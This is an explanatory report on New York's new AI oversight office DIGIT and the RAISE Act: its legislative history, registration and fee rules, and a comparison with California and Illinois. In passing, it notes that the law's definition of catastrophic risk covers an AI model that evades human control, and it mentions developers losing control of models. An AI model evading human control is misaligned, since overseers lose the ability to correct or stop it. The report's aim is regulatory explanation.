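# New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) and Governor Hochul's 2026 AI agenda

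## What did Governor Hochul announce in January 2026?

New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) in her State of the State address on January 13, 2026, along with measures on data brokers, AI-generated content, elections and children's safety online. DIGIT oversees the companies building the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. It is part of the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The office mainly administers the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), which takes effect on January 1, 2027. By that date, every large frontier developer, defined as one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must register with the office. DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates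 AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The AI industry calls its most capable current systems "frontier" models. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of frontier developers. New York defines frontier models by computing power, which is easier to measure than ability. Under the final text of the act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (S8828), a frontier model is a foundation model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. A foundation model is trained on broad data, produces general output, and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks.

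10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros, and an operation is a single step of arithmetic. A machine performing a billion billion operations a second would take a little over three years to reach that number. The count includes the original training run and everything after it, including fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose) and reinforcement learning (training by reward). A developer that builds on an existing model therefore adds its own computing to that model's total.

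### From a speech to a statute

New York's constitution requires the governor to send the legislature a message each year on the condition of the state. Governors use it to set out what they want from the coming session, but it has no legal force. Hochul delivered hers as a speech and a book of about 160 pages. In the book, Hochul (2026) called the proposals "the first step in defining the Governor's agenda" and left further policies and funding details to the budget.

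Hochul spoke for about an hour at the Egg, a performing arts center beside the Capitol in Albany. Her main theme was the cost of living, according to the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Affordability still top of mind for Hochul* (2026). The governor's press release, published in Orleans Hub's *Hochul’s ‘State of the State’ seeks more affordable, safer New York* (2026), puts the number of initiatives at more than 200. DIGIT takes up one line of the release, shortly above the item on ending state income tax on tips.

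A proposal from the speech can become law in several ways, including through a budget bill, which the governor submits directly to the legislature under Article VII of the constitution. One such bill, the New York State Legislature's *S. 9008 A. 10008* (2026), went to the Senate's Committee on Finance and the Assembly's Committee on Ways and Means in January. Budget bills carry policy as well as spending. Hochul's $260 billion budget of January 20 included her rules for data brokers, which lawmakers were to settle in the same talks as the spending plan by April 1, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Brokers to Face Transparency Rules Under NY Governor’s Plan* (2026). This gives the governor leverage, because lawmakers who want a budget on time have to deal with the policy too.

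S8828 followed the ordinary legislative process, in which a legislator introduces a bill, both houses pass the same text, and the governor signs or vetoes it. The official print, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), shows that Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it on January 8. The Assembly passed it on March 11, it reached the governor on March 20, and she signed it on March 27, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

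S8828 was also a chapter amendment, a tool New York governors often use. Every bill a governor signs becomes a numbered chapter of that year's laws. If the governor accepts a bill's aim but objects to its terms, she can sign it once lawmakers agree to pass a follow-up bill changing those terms, called a chapter amendment. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Hochul approved the RAISE Act on that condition on December 19, 2025.

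A governor can carry out some proposals without a bill by instructing a state agency, as Hochul did for a Department of Health consortium on AI in medicine.

### What Hochul promised for DIGIT

The book devotes two paragraphs to DIGIT on page 85, in a chapter on consumers and workers. Hochul proposed it as a "central, authoritative body for digital safety and technological governance". Its tasks would be devising new approaches, "ensuring consistent enforcement to keep New Yorkers safe online", and protecting New York's position as a state that invests in new technology.

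Hochul based her case partly on the state's record, listing laws on children's social media, developers of frontier models, companion chatbots (programs that pose as a friend), AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and prices that companies set with AI. She also cited federal inaction, writing that New York would keep finding new ways to protect people "in absence of action by the federal government".

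The federal government had acted a month earlier, but against state rules. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported that President Donald Trump's December 2025 executive order announced a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also dealt at length with preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

Hochul proposed to protect consumers, voters and young people. The passage on DIGIT doesn't mention catastrophic risk, and it mentions frontier developers only as subjects of existing laws. DIGIT, which began taking registrations in November, deals primarily with the risk that an AI model helps to kill or injure more than fifty people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A reader in January could reasonably have expected an office for scams, deepfakes and children's apps instead.

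Hochul announced no structure, budget, staff numbers or legal powers for the office. In the chapter's introduction, she promised New York the "strategic leadership and resources needed" to pioneer new approaches, but gave no figure. The book also does not name the parent agency. The governor's office told Bloomberg Government that DIGIT would be under DFS. The outlet's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026), published before the speech, reported this and described the office's task as enforcing "a suite of AI regulations".

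Four weeks later, on February 10, the law firm Ogletree Deakins noted in a summary, National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026), that the announcement lacked details on structure and authority. The firm could add only that DIGIT would apparently be a watchdog within DFS.

Hochul promised to "advance legislation" on data brokers, labels and elections, but said she would simply "create" DIGIT. The most likely reason is that a bill for such an office was already before the legislature, which may also explain why she said so little about DIGIT's powers. S8828, then five days old, provides for an office within DFS that reports to the DFS superintendent and implements the RAISE Act. The bill doesn't name the office, which Davis Polk called "as-yet-unnamed". Hochul could name it and describe it more grandly without asking lawmakers for anything more. But with no other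 statute behind it, the office would draw its powers from a law about frontier models, a much narrower subject than digital safety.

### The proposals that came with it

Most of Hochul's other technology proposals stand in the pages just after DIGIT, with a few in the chapters on research, schools, health and government efficiency:

- Data brokers, which collect and sell personal information, would register with the state, and New Yorkers could ask for deletion of certain data through one central request.
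- AI-generated content would carry provenance data, a label about its origins and creation.
- Deepfakes of people who had not consented, opposing candidates included, would be illegal for a set period before an election.
- Sharing false information about when and where elections take place, who may vote, or a person's registration would be illegal too.
- Online game platforms would have to verify ages, a duty that so far applied to social media.
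- Children would get the strictest privacy settings by default, with limits on messages from strangers and on chatbots built into social media.
- Parents would gain control over the payments their children make or receive online.
- State agencies would try out AI in permitting and procurement.
- The Department of Health would bring together experts to share data and practice on AI in health care.
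- Binghamton University would open an AI research center with a $30 million gift and $25 million from its parent, the State University of New York (SUNY).
- Empire AI, a consortium of universities and research institutions that shares a supercomputer in Buffalo, would bring its second system, Beta, into use.

Hochul also proposed regulating data brokers. She wrote that an average broker may hold more than 1,000 data points on one person, and that New York had never regulated the trade. The budget a week later added some details. Bloomberg Law reported that brokers would have to describe their data practices, tell consumers how to opt out of data sharing, and register every year with DFS, the department that was to house DIGIT.

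Hochul said in her speech that disclosures on AI-generated images and videos would let New Yorkers know "what's real and what's not", Newsday reported. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Pushes Tags on AI Content, No Political Deepfakes in NY* (2026) reports that the budget version would require companies that generate content with AI to tag it with identification data, and large platforms such as Meta and X to keep the tag. These tags could not do all that Hochul promised. A tag can show that an image came from an AI system, but its absence proves very little, because someone using a tool outside New York's reach can leave it off.

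New York already required campaigns to disclose their own use of AI close to an election. Hochul wanted to ban non-consensual deepfakes outright, including those not made by campaigns. The book does not specify how long the ban would last, but Newsday reported that she proposed 90 days in the speech. Her examples from 2024 were fake recordings of a New York politician and AI-generated calls that urged thousands of New Hampshire residents to skip a primary. She also cited a 2020 robocall that told 5,500 New Yorkers that voting by mail would give their details to police and debt collectors. She did not attribute that call to AI, but it is relevant to her separate proposal to ban false election information, which she described as covering falsehoods spread by any means.

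The children's measures were public before the speech. Axios' *Spotlight on New York* (2026) noted on January 9 that they would have to pass both the Assembly and the Senate. Hochul signed a law on companion chatbots and minors in October, which Levy (2026) covered for the Associated Press in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

The research funding proceeded separately. Empire AI Beta was fully online by August 5, according to the New York Governor's Office's *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026). SUNY described the Binghamton center as a public home for technical research into the safety, security and transparency of AI models. Hochul did not connect the center to DIGIT in the January book. By November she had linked the two, with the center due to work with DIGIT in reviewing companies' safety frameworks, Chip Dispatch reported.

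### First reactions

In a statement on the day of the speech, Tech:NYC (2026), the technology industry's local association, called DIGIT "a forward-thinking move" that supplies "the clear, consistent framework that both businesses and New Yorkers need". Its president, Julie Samuels, also praised the Binghamton center, the use of AI in state procurement and the next phase of self-driving car trials. The praise for DIGIT was premature, since Hochul had published no framework. Companies have an interest in dealing with a single regulator that interprets the rules consistently, but it was unclear whether DIGIT would be that regulator because Hochul had not said which laws it would enforce.

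The Business Council's *2026 State of the State Summary* (2026) lists DIGIT among the technology proposals without supporting or opposing it. The group, which represents New York businesses more broadly, did welcome Hochul's plans to loosen environmental review.

Legislators' doubts were about AI regulation as a whole. Gounardes, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the Senate, told Newsday that the law was the strongest of its kind in the country but that the state still had more to do on frontier models. He wanted future bills to restore some provisions negotiators had cut, and he warned against giving industry too much influence. Ed Ra, a Republican in the Assembly, thought the final RAISE Act had struck the right balance. He argued that lawmakers should listen to developers because "we're not experts in everything".

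Newsday did not quote either man on DIGIT, but their disagreement also applies to the office. An office that devises new approaches to AI needs technical knowledge, and the companies it oversees hold much of that knowledge.

Legislators had also introduced nearly a dozen AI bills of their own since the previous session. The broadest, Assemblymember Michaelle Solages's NY A.I. Act, would require developers to prove that their products would not harm New Yorkers, a heavier burden than anything in Hochul's agenda.

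The law firm Ogletree Deakins wrote in the National Law Review that many of the proposals would probably put New York at odds with a federal government that wanted less AI regulation.

### Timeline, December 2025 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws | Spangler |
| December 19, 2025 | Hochul signs the RAISE Act on condition that lawmakers amend it | Davis Polk |
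| January 8, 2026 | Gounardes introduces S8828, the rewritten RAISE Act | New York State Senate |
| January 13, 2026 | Hochul proposes DIGIT in the State of the State address | Orleans Hub |
| January 20, 2026 | Hochul's budget proposal includes rules for data brokers and AI labels | Bloomberg Government |
| March 11, 2026 | The Assembly passes S8828 | BillSponsor |
| March 27, 2026 | Hochul signs S8828 | BillSponsor |
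| July 2026 | Hochul orders a year-long halt to building large data centers | Spangler |
| August 5, 2026 | Hochul announces that Empire AI Beta is fully online | New York Governor's Office |
| September 21, 2026 | Hochul presents Marc Gilman, deputy director, as DIGIT's first full-time hire | Spangler |
| October 28, 2026 | Hochul signs the law on companion chatbots and minors | Levy |
| November 10, 2026 | DIGIT opens its registration portal, and Hochul launches the Binghamton center | Chip Dispatch |
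| November 17, 2026 | Attorney General Letitia James announces a unit to enforce AI safety laws | EconoTimes |
| December 2026 | Last weeks for large frontier developers to register before the January 1 deadline | EconoTimes |

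## How did the law behind the office come about?

The RAISE Act started as a bill to stop AI companies from releasing dangerous models and ended up mostly as a set of disclosure rules. State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it on March 27, 2025, and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the matching Assembly bill. Both houses passed an amended version in June. Hochul signed it in December on condition that lawmakers rewrite it, and in March 2026 she signed the rewrite, S8828. The rewrite created DIGIT, since the bill passed in June had not included an office.

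### Changes before the vote

Legislators softened the bill considerably before it reached Hochul. The first version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for their frontier models. They would have had to write a safety protocol, put safeguards in place and hire an outside auditor every year. A company could have been fined up to 5% of its total spending on that computing for a first violation and up to 15% for later ones.

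On June 3 the New York State Senate printed an amended text that replaced the March version's penalties, which were based on a company's computing costs, with fixed maximums of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The maximums stayed the same for a company that had spent $200 million on computing and fell for any that had spent more. Under the March version, a company with $1 billion in computing costs would have faced up to $50 million for a first violation.

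Another version followed on June 9, and both houses passed it on June 12, according to Plural Policy's *S 6953* (2025). Between June 3 and June 9, legislators removed the yearly audit and the entire section on employees who speak out. That section would have barred developers and their contractors from silencing or punishing an employee who had good reason to think the company's work posed a serious risk, even if the company was obeying the law. Employees could have gone to court, and a developer that retaliated could have owed each of them up to $10,000.

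Several other provisions were removed in the same week. One would have required a company to write a safety protocol before training its first frontier model. Another would have let courts disregard corporate structures designed to avoid liability.

Legislators also made it harder to hold a developer responsible for what other people do with its model. The June 3 version required only that the developer had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". The version that passed required that the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, that the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and that better design, security or safety measures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

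New York's law lacks audits and employee protections because the legislature never sent Hochul a bill that contained them.

### The December agreement

The bill reached Hochul on December 9, almost six months after it passed. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports that the technology industry had lobbied against it and that Hochul proposed changes to scale it back. She signed it on December 19, about a week after President Trump's order against state AI laws (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025).

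Hochul gave her reason in her signing message, where she wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". She also said that lawmakers had agreed to require published frameworks with standardized criteria, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, by the New York lawyers Berman and Oberfield (2025), quotes the message at length.

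Her complaint fairly described parts of the bill. It required developers to implement "appropriate safeguards" against "unreasonable risk" but defined neither phrase. A company might not have learned what they meant until the Attorney General sued it. S8828 instead lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, such as how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

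But a lack of specificity doesn't explain every change. The June bill specified a $10 million penalty and a $100 million spending threshold, and S8828 has neither. Those changes made the law less strict.

The agreement gave the industry a milder law but also created the office, which the industry has to pay for. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025) reported on the day of the signing that the revised bill would set up a regulator under DFS and charge developers an assessment fee. It also reported that developers would be liable for cyberattacks and other destructive events that their systems enable, but S8828 creates no such liability. The law's main penalties are for missing or defective documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of a company's own framework.

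### The June bill and the final law compared

S8828 repealed the entire article that the June bill had added to the general business law and put a new one in its place.

| | Passed in June 2025 (S6953B) | Final law (S8828) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with yearly revenue over $500 million, including affiliates |
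| Distilled models | Covered if their own computing cost is over $5 million | No separate rule |
| Unsafe models | Ban on deployment that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Maximum penalty in court | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Protection for employees who speak out | None | None |
| Who receives incident reports | The Attorney General and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | An office in DFS, now called DIGIT |
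| Start date | 90 days after signing | January 1, 2027 |

A start-up might raise $2 billion from investors and spend $300 million training one frontier model while it has almost no customers. Under the June bill, it would have been a large developer with every duty in the act. S8828 makes it an ordinary frontier developer, which has to report incidents, publish a short report on each new model and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but doesn't need a framework or have to register. The Attorney General's penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so it isn't clear what the start-up would risk by ignoring its duties.

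California's lawmakers also chose a revenue test. In their law's findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), they acknowledge that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

Revenue is at least easy to check. The June bill left developers to estimate their own computing costs from average published cloud prices, counting only the final training run of each model. Under that bill, a frontier model had to take more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million in computing. Once computing cost less than one dollar per billion billion operations, a model just over the 10^26 line would have fallen outside the law, and further price drops would have excluded larger models. S8828 has no cost test, so falling prices don't remove any models from its coverage.

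The change on distilled models is probably a loss for safety. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, and the smaller model gains much of the larger one's ability with far less computing. The March bill covered every model distilled from a frontier model, and the June bill covered those that cost more than $5 million. S8828 covers a distilled model only if it passes 10^26 operations itself, which most would not. The definition includes "material modifications" to an earlier model, but a distilled model is usually a separate model, so that phrase may not cover many of them.

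The June bill's central provision was a ban on unsafe releases. The ban also covered a company's own use of a model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance, because the bill defined "deploy" to include use by the developer. S8828 defines the word only as making a model available to others, and the act no longer forbids releasing a model on the grounds that it is too dangerous.

The remaining limit on releasing risky models is indirect. A large frontier developer has to follow its own framework, so a company that promises not to release models above a certain level of risk can be penalized for releasing one. But the company chooses that level, and it can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within thirty days. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, developers also no longer have to publish safety plans before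 releasing a model, though they still have to publish them.

The maximum penalty for a first violation is now $1 million, or 0.2% of the lowest revenue at which a company counts as large. The June bill also let the Attorney General ask a court for an order against a developer, but S8828 doesn't mention such orders.

S8828 is stricter than the June bill in some respects. It deals with harm to more than 50 people, rather than at least 100. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades human control, which the June bill mentioned only as something to test for. It covers a developer as soon as it begins training a frontier model, not just once it has finished. The June bill prohibited only false statements that a company made knowingly, while S8828 excuses a false statement only if the company made it in good faith and was reasonable in doing so, which means a careless claim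 about safety can now be a violation. However, S8828 requires companies to report a narrower range of incidents.

The stricter law was set to take effect 90 days after December 19, on March 19, 2026. Hochul signed S8828, which set a later start date, on March 27. On a literal reading, the stricter law was in force for the eight days in between.

### The case for copying California

California had enacted a frontier AI law, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and the industry wanted New York to follow it. The industry argued that developers release the same model across the country, so they would have to repeat the same work if each state had its own definitions and documents. A political ad against Bores warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to NPR reporting published by WYSU (2026).

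Hochul and the legislature accepted most of this. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes a law that closely tracks California's but departs from it in a few important ways. Some passages are almost identical. For example, both legislatures stated an intent to create more transparency and said that collective safety would depend in part on developers taking due care, though New York changed the "but" between those two clauses to "and".

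The industry didn't get everything it wanted. California allows fifteen days to report an incident, and Berman and Oberfield wrote that strong efforts to bring New York closer to that deadline failed.

They still criticized the result, arguing that the negotiations had "dampened considerably" the bill's reach, that the penalties were modest, and that New York had gone no further in substance than California. The text of S8828 supports the first two points. The third is too harsh, because New York requires large developers to register and pay for their own oversight, and California doesn't. They also treated a clause that lets companies blame third parties for a harm as one the governor had secured, but the June bill already had a nearly identical one.

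The argument for consistency is convincing for definitions and paperwork, because writing two versions of the same safety report protects nobody. It's much less convincing for penalties, since a larger fine in New York wouldn't have required companies to write different documents or change their procedures. The release ban is a harder case, because a company that couldn't offer a model in New York might well have held it back everywhere, and one state would in effect have decided for the whole country. People who think these models could kill on a large scale may see that as a reason to keep the ban, while those who want a national policy would see it as a reason to drop it.

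### The campaign against Bores

Bores ran in 2026 for the Manhattan seat in Congress that Jerry Nadler was leaving. He became the top target of Leading the Future, a political fund that technology executives and investors had set up to promote faster AI development and lighter regulation. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that the fund had raised more than $100 million. Groups that favor AI safety rules, including one backed by Anthropic, spent money to support him.

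Bores lost the Democratic primary on June 23 to Micah Lasher. The two sides had spent $27 million, according to Fortune (2026), and Lasher told the AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, a short news digest, gives the result as 39.1% to 35%, with $19.26 million spent for Bores and $8.15 million against him. If those figures are right, his opponents were outspent by more than two to one and still got the result they wanted, so it is hard to say what the money achieved. The result could not affect the RAISE Act, because Hochul had signed the final version three months before the primary.

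### New York, California and Illinois

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). All three laws set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations and for a large developer at $500 million in revenue.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (S8828) | Illinois (SB 315) |
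|---|---|---|---|
| Agency in charge | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, in DFS | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration | None | At least every two years | At least every year |
| Fee | None | Share of the cost of running the law | Share of the cost of running the law |
| Maximum penalty in court | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
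| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Protection for employees who speak out | Yes | No | Yes |

New York's registration system was unusual for only a few months. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same lists of owners, three contact people and $1,000-a-day penalty for failing to file, so its drafters evidently worked from New York's text. Both laws penalize anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without registering, but neither defines that term.

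From 2028, Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor each year, or within 90 days of first qualifying if that is later. The wording is very close to the audit clause in New York's June 3 text, a clause that legislators deleted six days later. The Illinois version adds that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. Companies must also publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

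The gap is wider on protections for employees. California's law includes whistleblower provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). Illinois's law does too, and both laws require large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York has no whistleblower provisions. S8828 leaves other laws untouched, so employees keep whatever protection New York's general labor law gives them. But the RAISE Act gives an engineer who sees a company misreport a dangerous test no specific right to tell DIGIT. This matters more in New York than it might elsewhere because, without audits, the office depends heavily on what companies choose to report.

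Lawyers disagree about how much the remaining differences matter. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers offer their models in all of them. Both descriptions are reasonable, because a company can use much of the same framework in all three states but has to deal with three agencies, two registration schedules and, in Illinois, an auditor.

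Three things are still unique to New York, and one is the office itself. California and Illinois gave the work to existing emergency agencies, while New York set up a new office inside a department that ordinarily supervises companies.

New York's wording on frameworks is also slightly tougher. In Illinois a company describes how it "approaches" each subject, and the California Legislature uses the same word in its summary of SB 53. In New York the company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A general statement of principles that satisfies California might not be enough for DIGIT, depending on how strictly the office and the Attorney General read those words.

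The most important difference is the power to make rules. According to the New York State Senate text, S8828 lets the office adopt regulations to implement the act and consider new reporting and publication requirements if it finds that they would help safety and transparency. These could cover information such as what happened after an incident and copies of companies' frameworks. Illinois's agency can design its own forms and publish guidance, but neither it nor California's has a general power to make rules. DIGIT could therefore ask companies for considerably more information than the legislature did, without waiting for a new bill. It probably couldn't use that power to bring back the ban on unsafe models, since lawmakers removed the ban from the act and allowed extra requirements only for information.

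## Which companies must register, and what must they disclose?

A company must register with DIGIT if it has trained or begun to train a frontier model, the model has some link to New York, and the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Chip Dispatch names OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that must register. A frontier developer with less revenue doesn't have to register, though some of the act's other duties still apply to it.

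Most AI developers will never have to register, because they build products on other companies' models or train much smaller ones. Some news coverage has made the requirement sound broader. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reported in September that AI developers would have to register and follow strict guidelines "come November". Only the registration portal opened in November, and the law's duties start on January 1.

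### The computing threshold

A model can cross the 10^26 threshold long after its first training run, because later training counts too. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, or 80% of the threshold. It then spends another 3 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning:

8 × 10^25 + 3 × 10^25 = 11 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26

The total is 10% over the threshold, so the model is a frontier model and the company is a frontier developer. If the company planned both stages from the start, it was probably a frontier developer from the first day of training, because the definition includes anyone who has started training and "intends to use" enough computing.

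The act doesn't specify how to count the computing used in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model makes many attempts at a task and the company adjusts it according to how well they scored. The attempts can take up much of the computing. They probably count, because the definition covers computing "for" reinforcement learning, which can't happen without them. If they didn't count and made up two-thirds of the 3 × 10^25 operations, the total would be 9 × 10^25 and the model would stay under the threshold.

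The rule is less clear when a company modifies someone else's model. Suppose a bank downloads a model that another developer trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and fine-tunes it with 10^21 more. The bank's version is a frontier model, because the total includes the original training run. Whether the bank is a frontier developer depends on how one reads the definition in the New York State Senate text, which covers a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the threshold. The bank itself used one hundred-thousandth of the threshold.

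If the original developer's computing counts as the bank's, a large bank would have to register and write a safety framework for a model it had barely changed. The narrower reading, in which only the bank's own computing counts, fits the wording better and seems more sensible. DIGIT could settle this by regulation.

DIGIT may also struggle to find companies that should have registered but didn't. The act doesn't require developers to publish how much computing a model took, either when they register or when they release it. OpenAI and Anthropic are known to train very large models, but a lesser-known company with a model at 1.05 × 10^26 operations could be hard to spot if it didn't register.

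### Revenue and the link to New York

The revenue test counts a company's gross revenue from every source, not just from AI or from customers in New York. It also includes the revenue of affiliates, meaning anyone who controls the company, anyone it controls, and anyone under the same control. An AI laboratory with $10 million in sales is therefore a large frontier developer if it belongs to a retailer with $40 billion in sales. The act doesn't define control, so there is some doubt about whether a laboratory must count the revenue of its biggest investor if that investor owns 30% and appoints several directors.

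The test uses the previous calendar year, so a company can become a large frontier developer one January and stop being one the next. For a company registering by January 1, 2027, the relevant year is 2026, which ends the day before. A company close to $500 million might not know whether it had to register until its accountants finished the year's books, several weeks after the deadline. Section 1428, which covers registration, has no grace period.

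Under section 1425, the act covers only frontier models that are developed, deployed, or operating at least partly in New York. A company's headquarters can be anywhere, so the act covers a company in California or France if New Yorkers can use its chatbot. It also covers a company that puts a model's weights online for anyone to download.

The act's reach is less clear for models that a company uses only internally. If all the computers running a model and all the employees using it are in Texas, the act doesn't apply to it. If one employee in Manhattan uses it over the internet, the model may be operating "in part" in New York, although a court might require a stronger connection.

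### Universities and Empire AI

Section 1426 exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York, but only "to the extent" that they do academic research on AI models. A university that trained a frontier model for a study would have no duties under the act. If it then sold access to the model, it would probably lose the exemption for that business, and its tuition fees would count towards the $500 million threshold.

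Universities in other states are not exempt. A university in Massachusetts that offered a frontier model to New Yorkers would have the same duties as a company, even if it had trained the model only for research.

The exemption for Empire AI, the state's computing consortium, is broader because it covers everything the consortium does, not just research. It also covers an institute defined in the same section of the economic development law. The new AI research center at Binghamton will use computing power developed through Empire AI, according to News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026). A company that rented the consortium's machines would not share its exemption.

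There is a reasonable case for sparing university researchers paperwork designed for large companies, but a weaker one for a blanket exemption, because training a model on a public supercomputer doesn't make it safer. If Empire AI trained a frontier model, it would not have to publish a safety framework or tell DIGIT if it lost control of the model. State officials could still impose their own rules on a project the state helps run, but this act doesn't require any.

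Government agencies also appear to be outside the act. Only a "person" can be a frontier developer, and the act's definition of "person" lists various kinds of business and "any other nongovernmental organization".

### Duties by company size

Chip Dispatch describes safety frameworks, incident reports and transparency reports as duties of large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also file incident reports and publish transparency reports, though their transparency reports can be shorter.

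| Duty | Frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Register with DIGIT and keep the registration current | No | Yes |
| Pay the assessment fee | No | Yes |
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | No | Yes |
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for each new model | No | Yes |
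| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Send DIGIT regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid misleading statements about following its framework | No | Yes |

DIGIT won't have a register of the smaller developers, so it will have to find them through their published reports or wait for them to contact it when something goes wrong.

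### The disclosure statement

A large frontier developer registers by filing a disclosure statement. Section 1428, which the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets out in full, bars the company from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current statement. The statement must give:

- the company's name and every other name it does business under
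- the address of its main place of business and of each office in New York
- its owners above a certain size
- three people to contact, the first of whom must answer questions from DIGIT and other government bodies.

This is mostly the information DIGIT needs to contact a company and send it a bill. The section doesn't require a company to name its models or describe what they can do. But the statement must contain "all the information required by the office", so DIGIT can add questions to the form.

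The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information it reported changes materially. A company that registered on December 1, 2026, would have to renew by December 1, 2028. If it moved its headquarters in 2027, it would probably have to file again then.

A private company must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, or did at any time in the previous five years. (A beneficial owner is the person who benefits from the shares, even if the shares are in someone else's name.) A publicly traded company has to list only current owners of 50% or more.

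Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, the same month registration opened. Suppose one investor owned 12% of the company and another had owned 6% until selling out in 2024. A statement filed before the listing would have had to name both, but one filed afterwards would name neither, and would list no owners at all unless someone owned at least half of the company. If Anthropic had filed before the listing, it would probably have to renew its statement, because the listing changed which owners it must report.

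Federal securities rules already require anyone who owns more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to disclose it, so DIGIT can still look up most of the current owners. The five-year history is harder to replace. It could show, for example, that a foreign government's investment fund had owned a large part of a laboratory until shortly before the laboratory went public.

The section is also unclear about which ownership rule applies to a private laboratory with a publicly traded parent. The 5% rule applies if either the developer or its ultimate parent is private, and the 50% rule applies if either one is publicly traded, so such a laboratory meets both conditions. This makes little difference if the parent owns the whole laboratory. But if the parent owns 80% and a founder owns the rest, only the 5% rule would require the company to name the founder.

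DIGIT must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. It may not publish their contact details, which suggests that it could publish the rest of the statements, including who owns the developers. The act exempts incident reports and internal risk assessments from New York's freedom of information law, but not disclosure statements. A journalist could therefore request one, though DIGIT might withhold parts of it under the law's general exceptions.

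### The fee

DFS must divide the direct and indirect costs of administering the act among the large frontier developers in "pro rata shares". The act sets no amount or upper limit, and it doesn't specify what the shares should be proportional to.

That choice could matter a great deal to the smaller companies on the list. Suppose the work costs $10 million a year and five companies with combined revenue of $60 billion split the cost. If they paid equally, each would owe $2 million. If they paid in proportion to revenue, a company with $30 billion would owe $5 million and one with $600 million would owe $100,000. Under either method, every new registrant lowers the bill for the others, so registered companies have some reason to tell DIGIT about competitors that haven't registered.

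DFS sends its virtual-currency licensees four quarterly bills based on estimates, followed by a final annual adjustment, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile*. DFS's regulation setting out this arrangement took effect in April 2023. It doesn't apply to AI developers, but DFS could bill them the same way.

Section 1428 also makes payment a condition of operating in New York. DFS can't calculate each company's share until it knows how many companies have registered, so the first bills will probably come after the January 1 deadline.

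### The first registrations

DIGIT opened its portal on November 10, which gave companies a little over seven weeks to register. In their reports that month, neither EconoTimes nor Chip Dispatch named a company that had registered or gave the amount of the fee. A spokesperson declined to tell reporters what the state would do about companies that failed to register.

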